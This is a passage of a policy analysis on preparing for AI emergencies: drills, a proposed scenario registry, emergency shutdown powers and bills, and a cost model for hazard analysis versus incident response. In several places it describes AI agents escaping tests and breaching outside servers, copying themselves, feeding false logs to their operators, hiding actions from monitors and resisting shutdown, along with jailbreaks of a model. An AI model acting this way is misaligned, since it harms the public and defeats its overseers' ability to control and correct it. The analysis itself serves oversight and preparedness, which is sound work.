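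Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Arena attack. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their training for the response at 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other ratings, including their own performance, the clarity of their roles and their organisation's communication. Nineteen of the 20 people who had attended only the real-time exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop.

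Interviews with 21 responders gave more specific evidence. One surgeon's decision to reserve operating theatre space for head injuries came directly from the exercise, and the surgeon believed it saved lives. Another responder wondered whether the practice would have helped as much after six months.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed a small number of volunteers who judged their own performance, so their evidence is weaker and less objective than they claim. They found no difference between people who had attended the exercises and people who had missed them, but this doesn't show that the exercises failed. Some people who had missed them followed colleagues who had attended, so both groups may have benefited.

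There is reasonable evidence that drills reveal gaps in plans, but little evidence that they improve performance in a real emergency. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) call the effect of exercises on the response to real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. Their own review covered how to design exercises, and only two of its 15 studies reported enough information to satisfy every quality criterion.

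A drill can also identify the right problems but lead to little change. In 2016, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic. Its report listed 22 lessons, according to *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020), a post on the local blog East Devon Watch. Local responders doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients into it to free beds.

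In June 2020 a health minister, Lord Bethell, told the House of Lords that the government had accepted all the recommendations (Hansard, 2020). But Peters reports in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine, that the Covid-19 inquiry heard the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils. Councils in England are responsible for social care, so the people best placed to act on the warning did not receive it.

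The government also kept its 2011 flu strategy. When Covid-19 arrived, it virtually abandoned that strategy, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024). The government has since replaced it with its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on early findings from a larger exercise, Pegasus.

### AI exercises so far

Governments have mostly held tabletop exercises. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from government and industry, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the organisers did not disclose the scenario, which is standard practice but prevents outsiders from learning much. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues,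 2024) called for regular federal drills whose results would be used to update the government's plans.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It found that there was no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to deciding when to involve more senior people or the authorities.

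Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write escalation procedures, train staff in them with regular exercises, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. They also say governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A drill that starts with an alert doesn't prepare people for that situation, so some drills should begin with an agent that escaped a week earlier.

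Later exercises confirmed the problem with thresholds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for cyberattacks. In the second round, an open-weight competitor appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

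Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and had no baseline assessment of which critical systems were most exposed. A discussion can reveal such gaps, but it can't show whether anyone could have stopped the attacks. RAND also ran a scenario about a robot insurgency four times with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

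Companies' own exercises are less visible. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have been privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can shape the laws that would follow, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

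Preparing for public anger is reasonable, but it doesn't shorten the emergency. Curi doesn't describe staff stopping a model. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. These could include technical drills, but OpenAI gave no results. Anthropic declined to comment.

At least one company, the AI chip and model maker NVIDIA, has committed in writing to regular safety drills for "foreseeable, fast-moving emergency scenarios", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *AI Security Priorities* still lists more specialised exercises, such as those for a stolen model or corrupted training data, as future work.

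### The Scenario Response Registry

An exercise inside one company can't show whether its plan is compatible with other organizations' plans. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in preparations that mostly benefit others, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry to address the problem. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and share one format so that the authority could compare them.

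One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself to outside servers but fails to improve itself. Suppose the developer plans to ask the cloud provider to suspend the account within an hour, but the provider plans to have its lawyers check any such request, which takes up to two days. The agency plans to step in once the provider reports a problem, but the provider has no plan to report one. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the model running for up to two days while the agency waits for a report.

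Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond and forfeit the money if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would be hard to enforce, because someone has to establish that the trigger was met. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw the warning and judged that the test could continue. A company in that position would probably argue that its trigger had never applied.

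Mengesha also warns that the scenario library might be too narrow, or too broad to prepare for. Companies might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file plans they can't or won't carry out. Either companies or officials might steer the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. The remedy is regular review. The smallest useful version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises.

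Tabletop exercises would reveal conflicting plans, but a company without a working stop command can still describe one convincingly. The registry should also collect results from functional exercises, such as the measured time to halt a run. The registry is still an untested proposal, though two or three companies and a cloud provider could start a trial without a new law.

### Practising for events that nobody foresaw

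Planners can rehearse only the emergencies they imagine, so drills may miss the same risks as the hazard analysis behind them. Cygnus supports this objection. Britain had prepared for flu on the theory that being "ready for flu" meant being "ready for anything". The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that flu had proved an imperfect model for Covid-19. Health services already tested, traced and isolated patients with rare, dangerous infections, but planners kept that programme separate from pandemic planning and never prepared to expand it. More flu drills would have improved Britain's response to flu, but not necessarily to Covid-19.

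Defenders of drills reply that they teach skills that any emergency requires. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that "generic capabilities" matter everywhere. Manchester offers some support, since staff rehearsed an attack on an airport and then responded to one on a concert venue, changing their procedures as they went. But both involved a suicide bombing with many casualties, so staff did not have to apply the lessons to a very different emergency. Merron (2025), in *Pandemic Preparedness*, assured Parliament that the lessons of Exercise Pegasus, which used one disease, would apply to many, but the same assumption had failed before.

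The reply is strongest for decisions and communication. Staff would need to find someone with authority to stop a run, stop it, and warn an outside company whether an agent escaped through a download service or an unknown flaw. A drill with an impatient research manager would have been good practice for the decision OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June. It would have done little about Anthropic's false police tip, because staff did not know there was anything to respond to. Drills therefore shorten the time to contain an incident more reliably than the time to detect it.

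Planners can also make scenarios less dependent on their own foresight. The inquiry recommended building a range of scenarios from the characteristics a disease might have, instead of from one named disease. An AI developer could do the same with four yes-or-no questions: whether the agent hides its actions, whether it spreads within minutes, whether it runs on servers the developer controls, and whether it has already harmed outsiders. The answers produce 16 combinations, including some that no one would have thought of. Drawing one at random for each exercise would stop planners from returning to the escapes they already understand.

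## Government emergency powers

A developer that can stop a model may still decide to keep it running, as OpenAI's staff did with their hacking test on 27 June. Emergency powers let a government overrule that decision. The US government did so in June 2026, when it used an export law to force two Anthropic models offline. Within six weeks, members of Congress had written two bills to create emergency powers for AI.

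### The parts of an emergency power

Suppose officials receive reports that an AI agent is breaking into hospital networks, and its developer thinks the reports are exaggerated. The law has to define a trigger, the event or condition that allows an order, such as ten deaths or a serious risk of ten deaths, and set how much evidence officials need. If one unconfirmed report is enough, they can act within the hour, but some of their orders will be mistakes.

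If a single minister decides when to use emergency powers, the government can act quickly but might also use them against a company it dislikes. A judge would be more independent but usually slower. The range of available orders also matters, because officials who can order only a complete shutdown may hesitate to do so, or may do so for a problem that blocking a few accounts would solve.

A developer needs the technical ability to comply with an emergency order. For example, it can't shut out one group of users if it can't tell who belongs to that group. Court review lets the developer challenge the order, and an expiry date ends it unless officials justify it again.

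A law can allow a short emergency suspension of a model on weak evidence, but it should require much better evidence for a long one. Suppose that suspending a model costs $10 million a day and would certainly prevent a $1 billion disaster if one is coming. A three-day suspension costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 3 per cent. At 18 days the chance has to be above 18 per cent, and at 45 days above 45 per cent.

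### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners, who used it to defend software against attack. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

| Date | What happened |
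|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter from the Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models |
| The same night | Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| Friday 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

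The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, both models were off by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

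The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act's regulations, Commerce can send a company a private letter that immediately requires an export licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

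Export law fits this case poorly. Export rules could plausibly cover a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model online, and using American software from abroad has not traditionally counted as an export. The House passed a bill in January to change that, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some of a model's answers count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

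The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor software flaws.

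Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published nothing to rebut it. If Anthropic is right, the suspension denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

The order did bring some benefits. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

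In return, customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and software defenders lost Mythos 5. The new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the disruption. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff could have kept out researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic later warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that this could seriously damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). During the suspension, FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent.

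The episode also looked political. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The government may still have acted purely for security reasons, but it published no criteria, so outsiders could not check. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies for them.

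Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a process two days before the letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism.

### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose lead sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, dates from the same week. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

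| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, or loss of control | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Evidence | A determination that the incident occurred | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with reasons |
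| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Range of orders | Anything from suspending one account to a shutdown | A limit on all or part of a model's development, release or internal use |
| Ability to comply | Developers must be able to cut off users and shut the model down | Each order sets a timeline for compliance |
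| Court review | An appeals court, if the company petitions within 60 days | A district court, once there is a final order |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which Commerce can renew |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |

Lieu and Moran's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents their bill as a response to both the June suspension and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either.

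The July breach began in a hacking test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue the opposite. The bill also applies to technology that companies make available to others, and OpenAI never meant to release one of the two models involved.

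The June case fails for a different reason. The Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, and nobody has reported that Fable 5 harmed anyone, resisted a shutdown or hid anything from its monitors. The model answered a request that its filter should perhaps have blocked.

The trigger is otherwise very broad, because it defines loss of control to include any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that changed a safety setting without permission would qualify, although the response would have to be proportionate. A better definition would require harm or a serious risk of it, and end the exclusion for testing as soon as an agent acts on a computer outside the test.

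The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and development, so it applies to tests like those of July. Its threshold is much higher, though, and the Hugging Face breach might not have met it. Even with a perfect trigger, emergency powers would have come too late, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the breach ended. The Kill Switch Act would give a developer 15 days to report an incident it knows about.

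The FRONTIER Act would have allowed a narrower order in June. Under the act, Commerce can restrict particular users or uses, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. Such an order might have stopped Fable 5 from answering requests to find software flaws while Anthropic fixed the filter. Each order also has to state the conditions for lifting it and describe the fix, if one is possible.

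Court review of provisional orders is weak. Commerce can issue one without a full finding and, in an emergency, without warning the developer. The developer can ask for a hearing at Commerce within ten days, and Commerce then has 30 days to decide. No judge can review the order until Commerce makes it final, unless the developer claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A suspension as long as June's could therefore begin and end without any judge considering the evidence. Commerce can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts, but a single order can do a lot of damage.

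The bill would also make its procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to rule out improvised orders like June's. The government could still use export law by claiming a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals.

Other proposals are less developed. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists a Senate bill, another House bill by Representative Kean, and an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch. California's existing law on frontier AI, in force since January, deals mainly with disclosure and reporting.

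### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would also have to agree, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

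Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models and notify Commerce of any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under present law. In June, the Commerce Department needed only a letter to act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to rewrite part of the draft.

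A company that loses its best model overnight to a government order has good reason to want a judge involved. But requiring a judge to approve the order before it takes effect can slow the response when speed matters most. The 72 hours allowed for reporting would alone exceed the roughly 58 hours between the first theft of secrets at Hugging Face and the agents' last action there.

The two approaches could be combined by letting officials issue a first order themselves and requiring a judge to review it within about a week. The government could then act in the first hours, and a mistake like the one Anthropic alleges would last days instead of weeks.

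### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had AI-specific powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

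The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU law's research exemption exempts the companies' internal tests. This resembles the gap in the Kill Switch Act. Lawmakers had reason to protect testing, because developers who fear punishment for what a test reveals may test less. But the July incidents showed that tests can harm outsiders.

Zhang and colleagues explain that developers who follow the EU's code of practice must define levels of dangerous ability, including at least one that no current model has reached. These developers must also estimate when their models might pass the highest level, which gives officials time to plan.

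China has added AI to its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. The national plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as needing mass monitoring and prevention. The system already assigns responsibilities and can mobilise people and supplies quickly, so officials wouldn't have to decide during an AI emergency which agencies should take part.

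China's system is less prepared for the technical side. Zhang and colleagues say its measures for reducing catastrophic AI risk before an emergency are underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require tests for dangerous abilities and make developers commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability.

### Who can carry out an order

In June, one company ran both models and obeyed the order. A harder case might involve a cloud provider, a network operator or the owner of a data centre, each with a different way to stop the system. Feldgoise and co-authors advise officials to work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to confirm that it worked.

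*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version.

The Kill Switch Act might not reach this firm, because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act is better on paper, because an order against the original model also covers modified versions and binds anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. Neither bill would give officials a way to identify which data centre to contact.

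Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough today, so it is not a dependable last resort. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be at one of many small sites. If it can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

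Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders. The Kill Switch Act does require a working switch, but only for systems that the developer still controls. Both Acts would be more useful with regular exercises that included cloud providers and data centres.

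### Objections and replies

Critics say the triggers for emergency powers are too vague. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for an off switch leave unclear who would use it, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Anthropic made a similar point in June, arguing that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

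The two bills resolve some of this by specifying the official, the orders and the size of the harm, but not how likely the harm must be. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending *risk*, which could include a small chance of a disaster years away. Requiring the harm itself to be near would fix this.

A second worry is that a government could abuse this power by threatening to suspend a model because its owner had criticised the president or refused a military contract. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection, since Commerce must give written reasons, inform Congress within three days and publish final orders. These rules would make abuse more visible, but a company might give in to a threat long before Commerce published anything. Faster court review would protect companies better. The government can already suspend models, as events in June showed,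 so refusing to pass a law would leave companies with less protection.

Shutting down a model can also hurt the people who depend on it. A hospital might lose the software that sorts its emergency patients. The Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and lists milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps help only if the hospital has a working substitute. Officials should know which services rely on a model before they order it shut down.

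False alarms are likely because officials will act on early, incomplete reports. Short first orders, partial restrictions, and routine checks of whether other available models can do the same thing reduce the damage. In June, such a check might have taken only a few days.

Some critics think a mandatory kill switch would itself be dangerous. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, takes this view. Another opinion piece, in CyberScoop, compares the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, and recommends mandatory testing, stronger security rules and clear liability instead.

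The comparison between the Kill Switch Act and the Clipper Chip is only partly right. The government would have held the Clipper Chip's keys, while the Act leaves the switch with the developer. Developers can already turn off models they host, but a tested command that stops every copy at once would be a valuable target for attackers, who could use it to disable services across a country. Developers would need to guard it closely, for example by requiring two people to approve its use.

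A government can also shut down only the AI systems within its reach. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The quotation in the title refers to systems built in the United States, which a British switch might not affect. This is a strong objection to a kill switch in a country with few frontier developers and a weaker one in the United States, though no country can recall a model whose weights are already public.

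Supporters add that a reliable off switch could speed up AI's adoption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast. Customers may well trust a system more if its developer can stop it, though they also learned in June that the government can take a product away overnight.

### Triggers that depend on hazard analysis

Some triggers need much more advance work than others. The table orders them from least to most.

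| Trigger | Example | What officials must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Ten deaths | How to count the harm and link it to a model |
| Observed behaviour | A model interferes with its own shutdown | What monitors can see, and which behaviour is normal |
| Dangerous ability | A jailbroken model gives new help to attackers | Which abilities lead to which harms, and what other tools already offer |
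| Expected harm | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths | The likely path from the model to the deaths, and roughly how probable it is |

Emergency powers triggered by a death count require little hazard analysis, but officials can't use them until people have died. A trigger based on expected harm could prevent those deaths, but only if somebody has already studied how the harm would come about. Otherwise, officials have to argue during the emergency about what a technical finding means.

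After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it demands and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first two, if Anthropic's tests are right. If an agreed scale had existed on 12 June, the government and Anthropic could have argued about the finding's score.

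The companies writing the scale would be subject to it, so officials should test it on past cases before relying on it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI took a broader approach in their 2025 risk framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The framework sets "yellow lines" that call for more oversight and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release, and it includes tests for abilities such as helping people obtain dangerous pathogens.

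Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if it has already published methods for making one. If it never publishes any, it can restrict a model for months without an assessment. Congress could close this loophole by giving Commerce a deadline to publish the methods and barring final orders that aren't based on them.

Provisional orders shouldn't have to meet the same condition, because the first report of a new danger may not fit any published method. An official who learns that an agent is spreading through hospital networks needs to know who runs it and who can cut it off, and can find out later how it got there. If developers kept a current list of each model's hosts and large customers, it would help in any such emergency.

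## Dividing effort between the two

Monitors, drills and tighter sandboxes draw on the same staff and money, so a developer has to decide how much each should get. Economists have long studied a simpler version of this choice. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, distinguishes two kinds of spending against a possible loss. "Self-protection", such as a burglar alarm, makes the loss less likely, while "self-insurance", such as a sprinkler system, makes it smaller.

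Hazard analysis is mainly self-protection, and incident response is mainly self-insurance. Ehrlich and Becker accepted that the distinction is somewhat artificial, because many measures do both. Least privilege, for example, makes a break-in less likely and limits the damage from one.

The two kinds of spending partly replace each other. If sprinklers halve the damage from a fire, preventing a fire saves half as much as before. In Ehrlich and Becker's analysis, people who dislike risk have a clear reason to buy self-insurance, because it makes the worst outcome less bad. They have a weaker reason to buy self-protection, because someone who pays for an alarm and still loses everything to a burglar ends up worse off than if they had never bought it.

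### A formula with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has six units of effort available next year, each perhaps a few members of staff. It puts *a* units into hazard analysis and *r* into response, so *a* + *r* = 6. With no effort on either, the probability of a serious incident is 0.4 and the incident would cost $100 million, so the expected harm is $40 million. These numbers are invented, so we can use them to show how the best division changes with circumstances, but not to work out how a real developer should divide its effort.

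Expected harm = *P* × *D*

*P* = *u* + (0.4 − *u*) × e^(−*a*/2)

*D* = *i* + (100 − *i*) × e^(−*r*/2)

*P* is the probability of an incident once the analysis is done, and *D* is the harm from an incident, in millions of dollars, once the response capacity is in place. The unforeseen share *u* is the part of the probability that no added hazard analysis would remove, for instance because every team has the same blind spots. The irreversible share *i* is the part of the harm that no response can limit or repair. Because the terms are exponential, each unit of spending removes about 39 per cent of what that kind of spending can still remove, so the first unit does more than the second.

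If *u* = 0.1 and *i* = 20, analysis could remove three quarters of the probability and response could remove four fifths of the harm.

| Analysis *a* | Response *r* | Probability *P* | Harm *D* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.28 | 26.6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 30.8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 37.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 49.4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.12 | 68.5 | 8.5 |
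| 6 | 0 | 0.11 | 100.0 | 11.5 |

The best split is about 2.7 units of effort for hazard analysis and 3.3 for incident response, though an even split is almost as good. Putting all the effort into either one is much worse.

The best split is the one at which one more unit of hazard analysis would cut expected harm by the same proportion as one more unit of incident response, here 17 per cent. If a unit of response would cut it by more, the developer should move effort from analysis to response until the proportions match. Only proportions matter because expected harm is a product of factors, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula for extinction risk.

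With these curves, the two match when the unforeseen share is as large a fraction of the remaining probability as the irreversible share is of the remaining harm:

*u* / *P* = *i* / *D*

At the best split above, *u* is 0.1 out of 0.177 and *i* is 20 out of 35.5, which is 56 per cent in both cases. Solving the equation for *a* gives

*a* = 3 + ln((0.4 − *u*) / *u*) − ln((100 − *i*) / *i*)

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 6. The 3 is half the budget. The next term is larger when analysis can remove more of the probability, and the last term is larger when response can remove more of the harm. A developer that can't estimate either share precisely can still ask which of the two has more left to remove, and put its next hire there.

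### Four combinations of surprise and lasting harm

The best split depends heavily on *u* and *i*. The last column below shows how much one extra unit of effort would reduce expected harm, whether spent on hazard analysis or incident response.

| Situation | *u* | *i* | Best *a* | Best *r* | Expected harm at best split | Expected harm at an even split | Cut from one extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
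| Few surprises, repairable harm | 0.1 | 20 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 17% |
| Many surprises, repairable harm | 0.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 8% |
| Few surprises, lasting harm | 0.1 | 80 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 6% |
| Many surprises, lasting harm | 0.3 | 80 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 2% |

A familiar coding agent on the developer's own servers might cause few surprises, and most of the harm it did could be repaired. A new kind of agent on the same servers could cause many surprises, but staff could still stop it and restore the files. Hazard analysis would have little information to use in this second case, so nearly all the effort should go into incident response.

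By contrast, when a developer is considering publishing the weights of a model known to help people make dangerous pathogens, almost all the effort should go into hazard analysis before the decision, because the danger is familiar and nobody can recall the weights. The same reasoning supports Wildavsky's exception for irreversible dangers.

The worst combination is an agent with unfamiliar abilities that could copy itself to machines the developer can't reach. The best split still leaves $27.2 million of the original $40 million expected loss. Even an unlimited budget would leave $24 million, because neither investment can reduce the remaining 0.3 probability or $80 million loss.

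A developer in that position can also reduce its exposure by running fewer agents, giving them fewer connections or waiting. If expected harm is proportional to the number of agents, running 12 per cent fewer reduces it as much as unlimited spending on analysis and response would. The developer loses the work those agents would have done, but it can choose which work to give up. OpenAI, for example, could have dropped the test tasks that no model had ever solved.

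Waiting only helps if something improves in the meantime; otherwise the same danger arrives later. If six months of work in a closed environment lowered *u* from 0.3 to 0.1, the best split would leave $11.4 million of expected harm instead of $27.2 million.

### Choosing without knowing the shares

No developer knows its *u* or *i*, and capture-recapture can't count hazards that nobody imagined. Staff will therefore probably disagree, and those who want more analysis may simply think *u* is smaller.

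Mengesha describes Robust Decision Making, a way to plan under this kind of disagreement. Planners test each strategy against many possible futures, without trying to agree on a forecast, and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. The four situations in the table are enough for a small version of this test.

An even split costs at most $2.7 million more than the best split, whichever situation is real. Suppose a developer puts 5.5 units into analysis because it expects few surprises and lasting harm. If there are many surprises and the harm is repairable, its expected harm is $25.1 million, compared with $9.5 million under the best split. The opposite mistake, putting 5.5 units into response when there are few surprises and the harm is lasting, costs just as much.

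The exact tie comes from the symmetry of the invented numbers, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that symmetry. Extreme splits do well only when the developer has judged both shares correctly. A developer should therefore stay near the middle until it has good evidence about a particular system. It should also judge each system separately, because a model with published weights presents a different situation from one kept on the company's own servers.

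### Analysis makes response better

The formula understates the value of analysis because it treats the two investments as separate, although responders also use the results of analysis. If every four units of analysis also counted as one unit of response, then with few surprises and repairable harm, the best *a* would rise from 2.7 to about 3.6, and expected harm would fall from $6.3 million to $5.3 million.

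Incident response also improves hazard analysis. An incident adds a hazard to the list only if staff notice and review it. This benefit builds up from year to year, so a formula for a single year misses it. A developer that expects to run similar agents for several years therefore has a reason to spend more on detection at the start.

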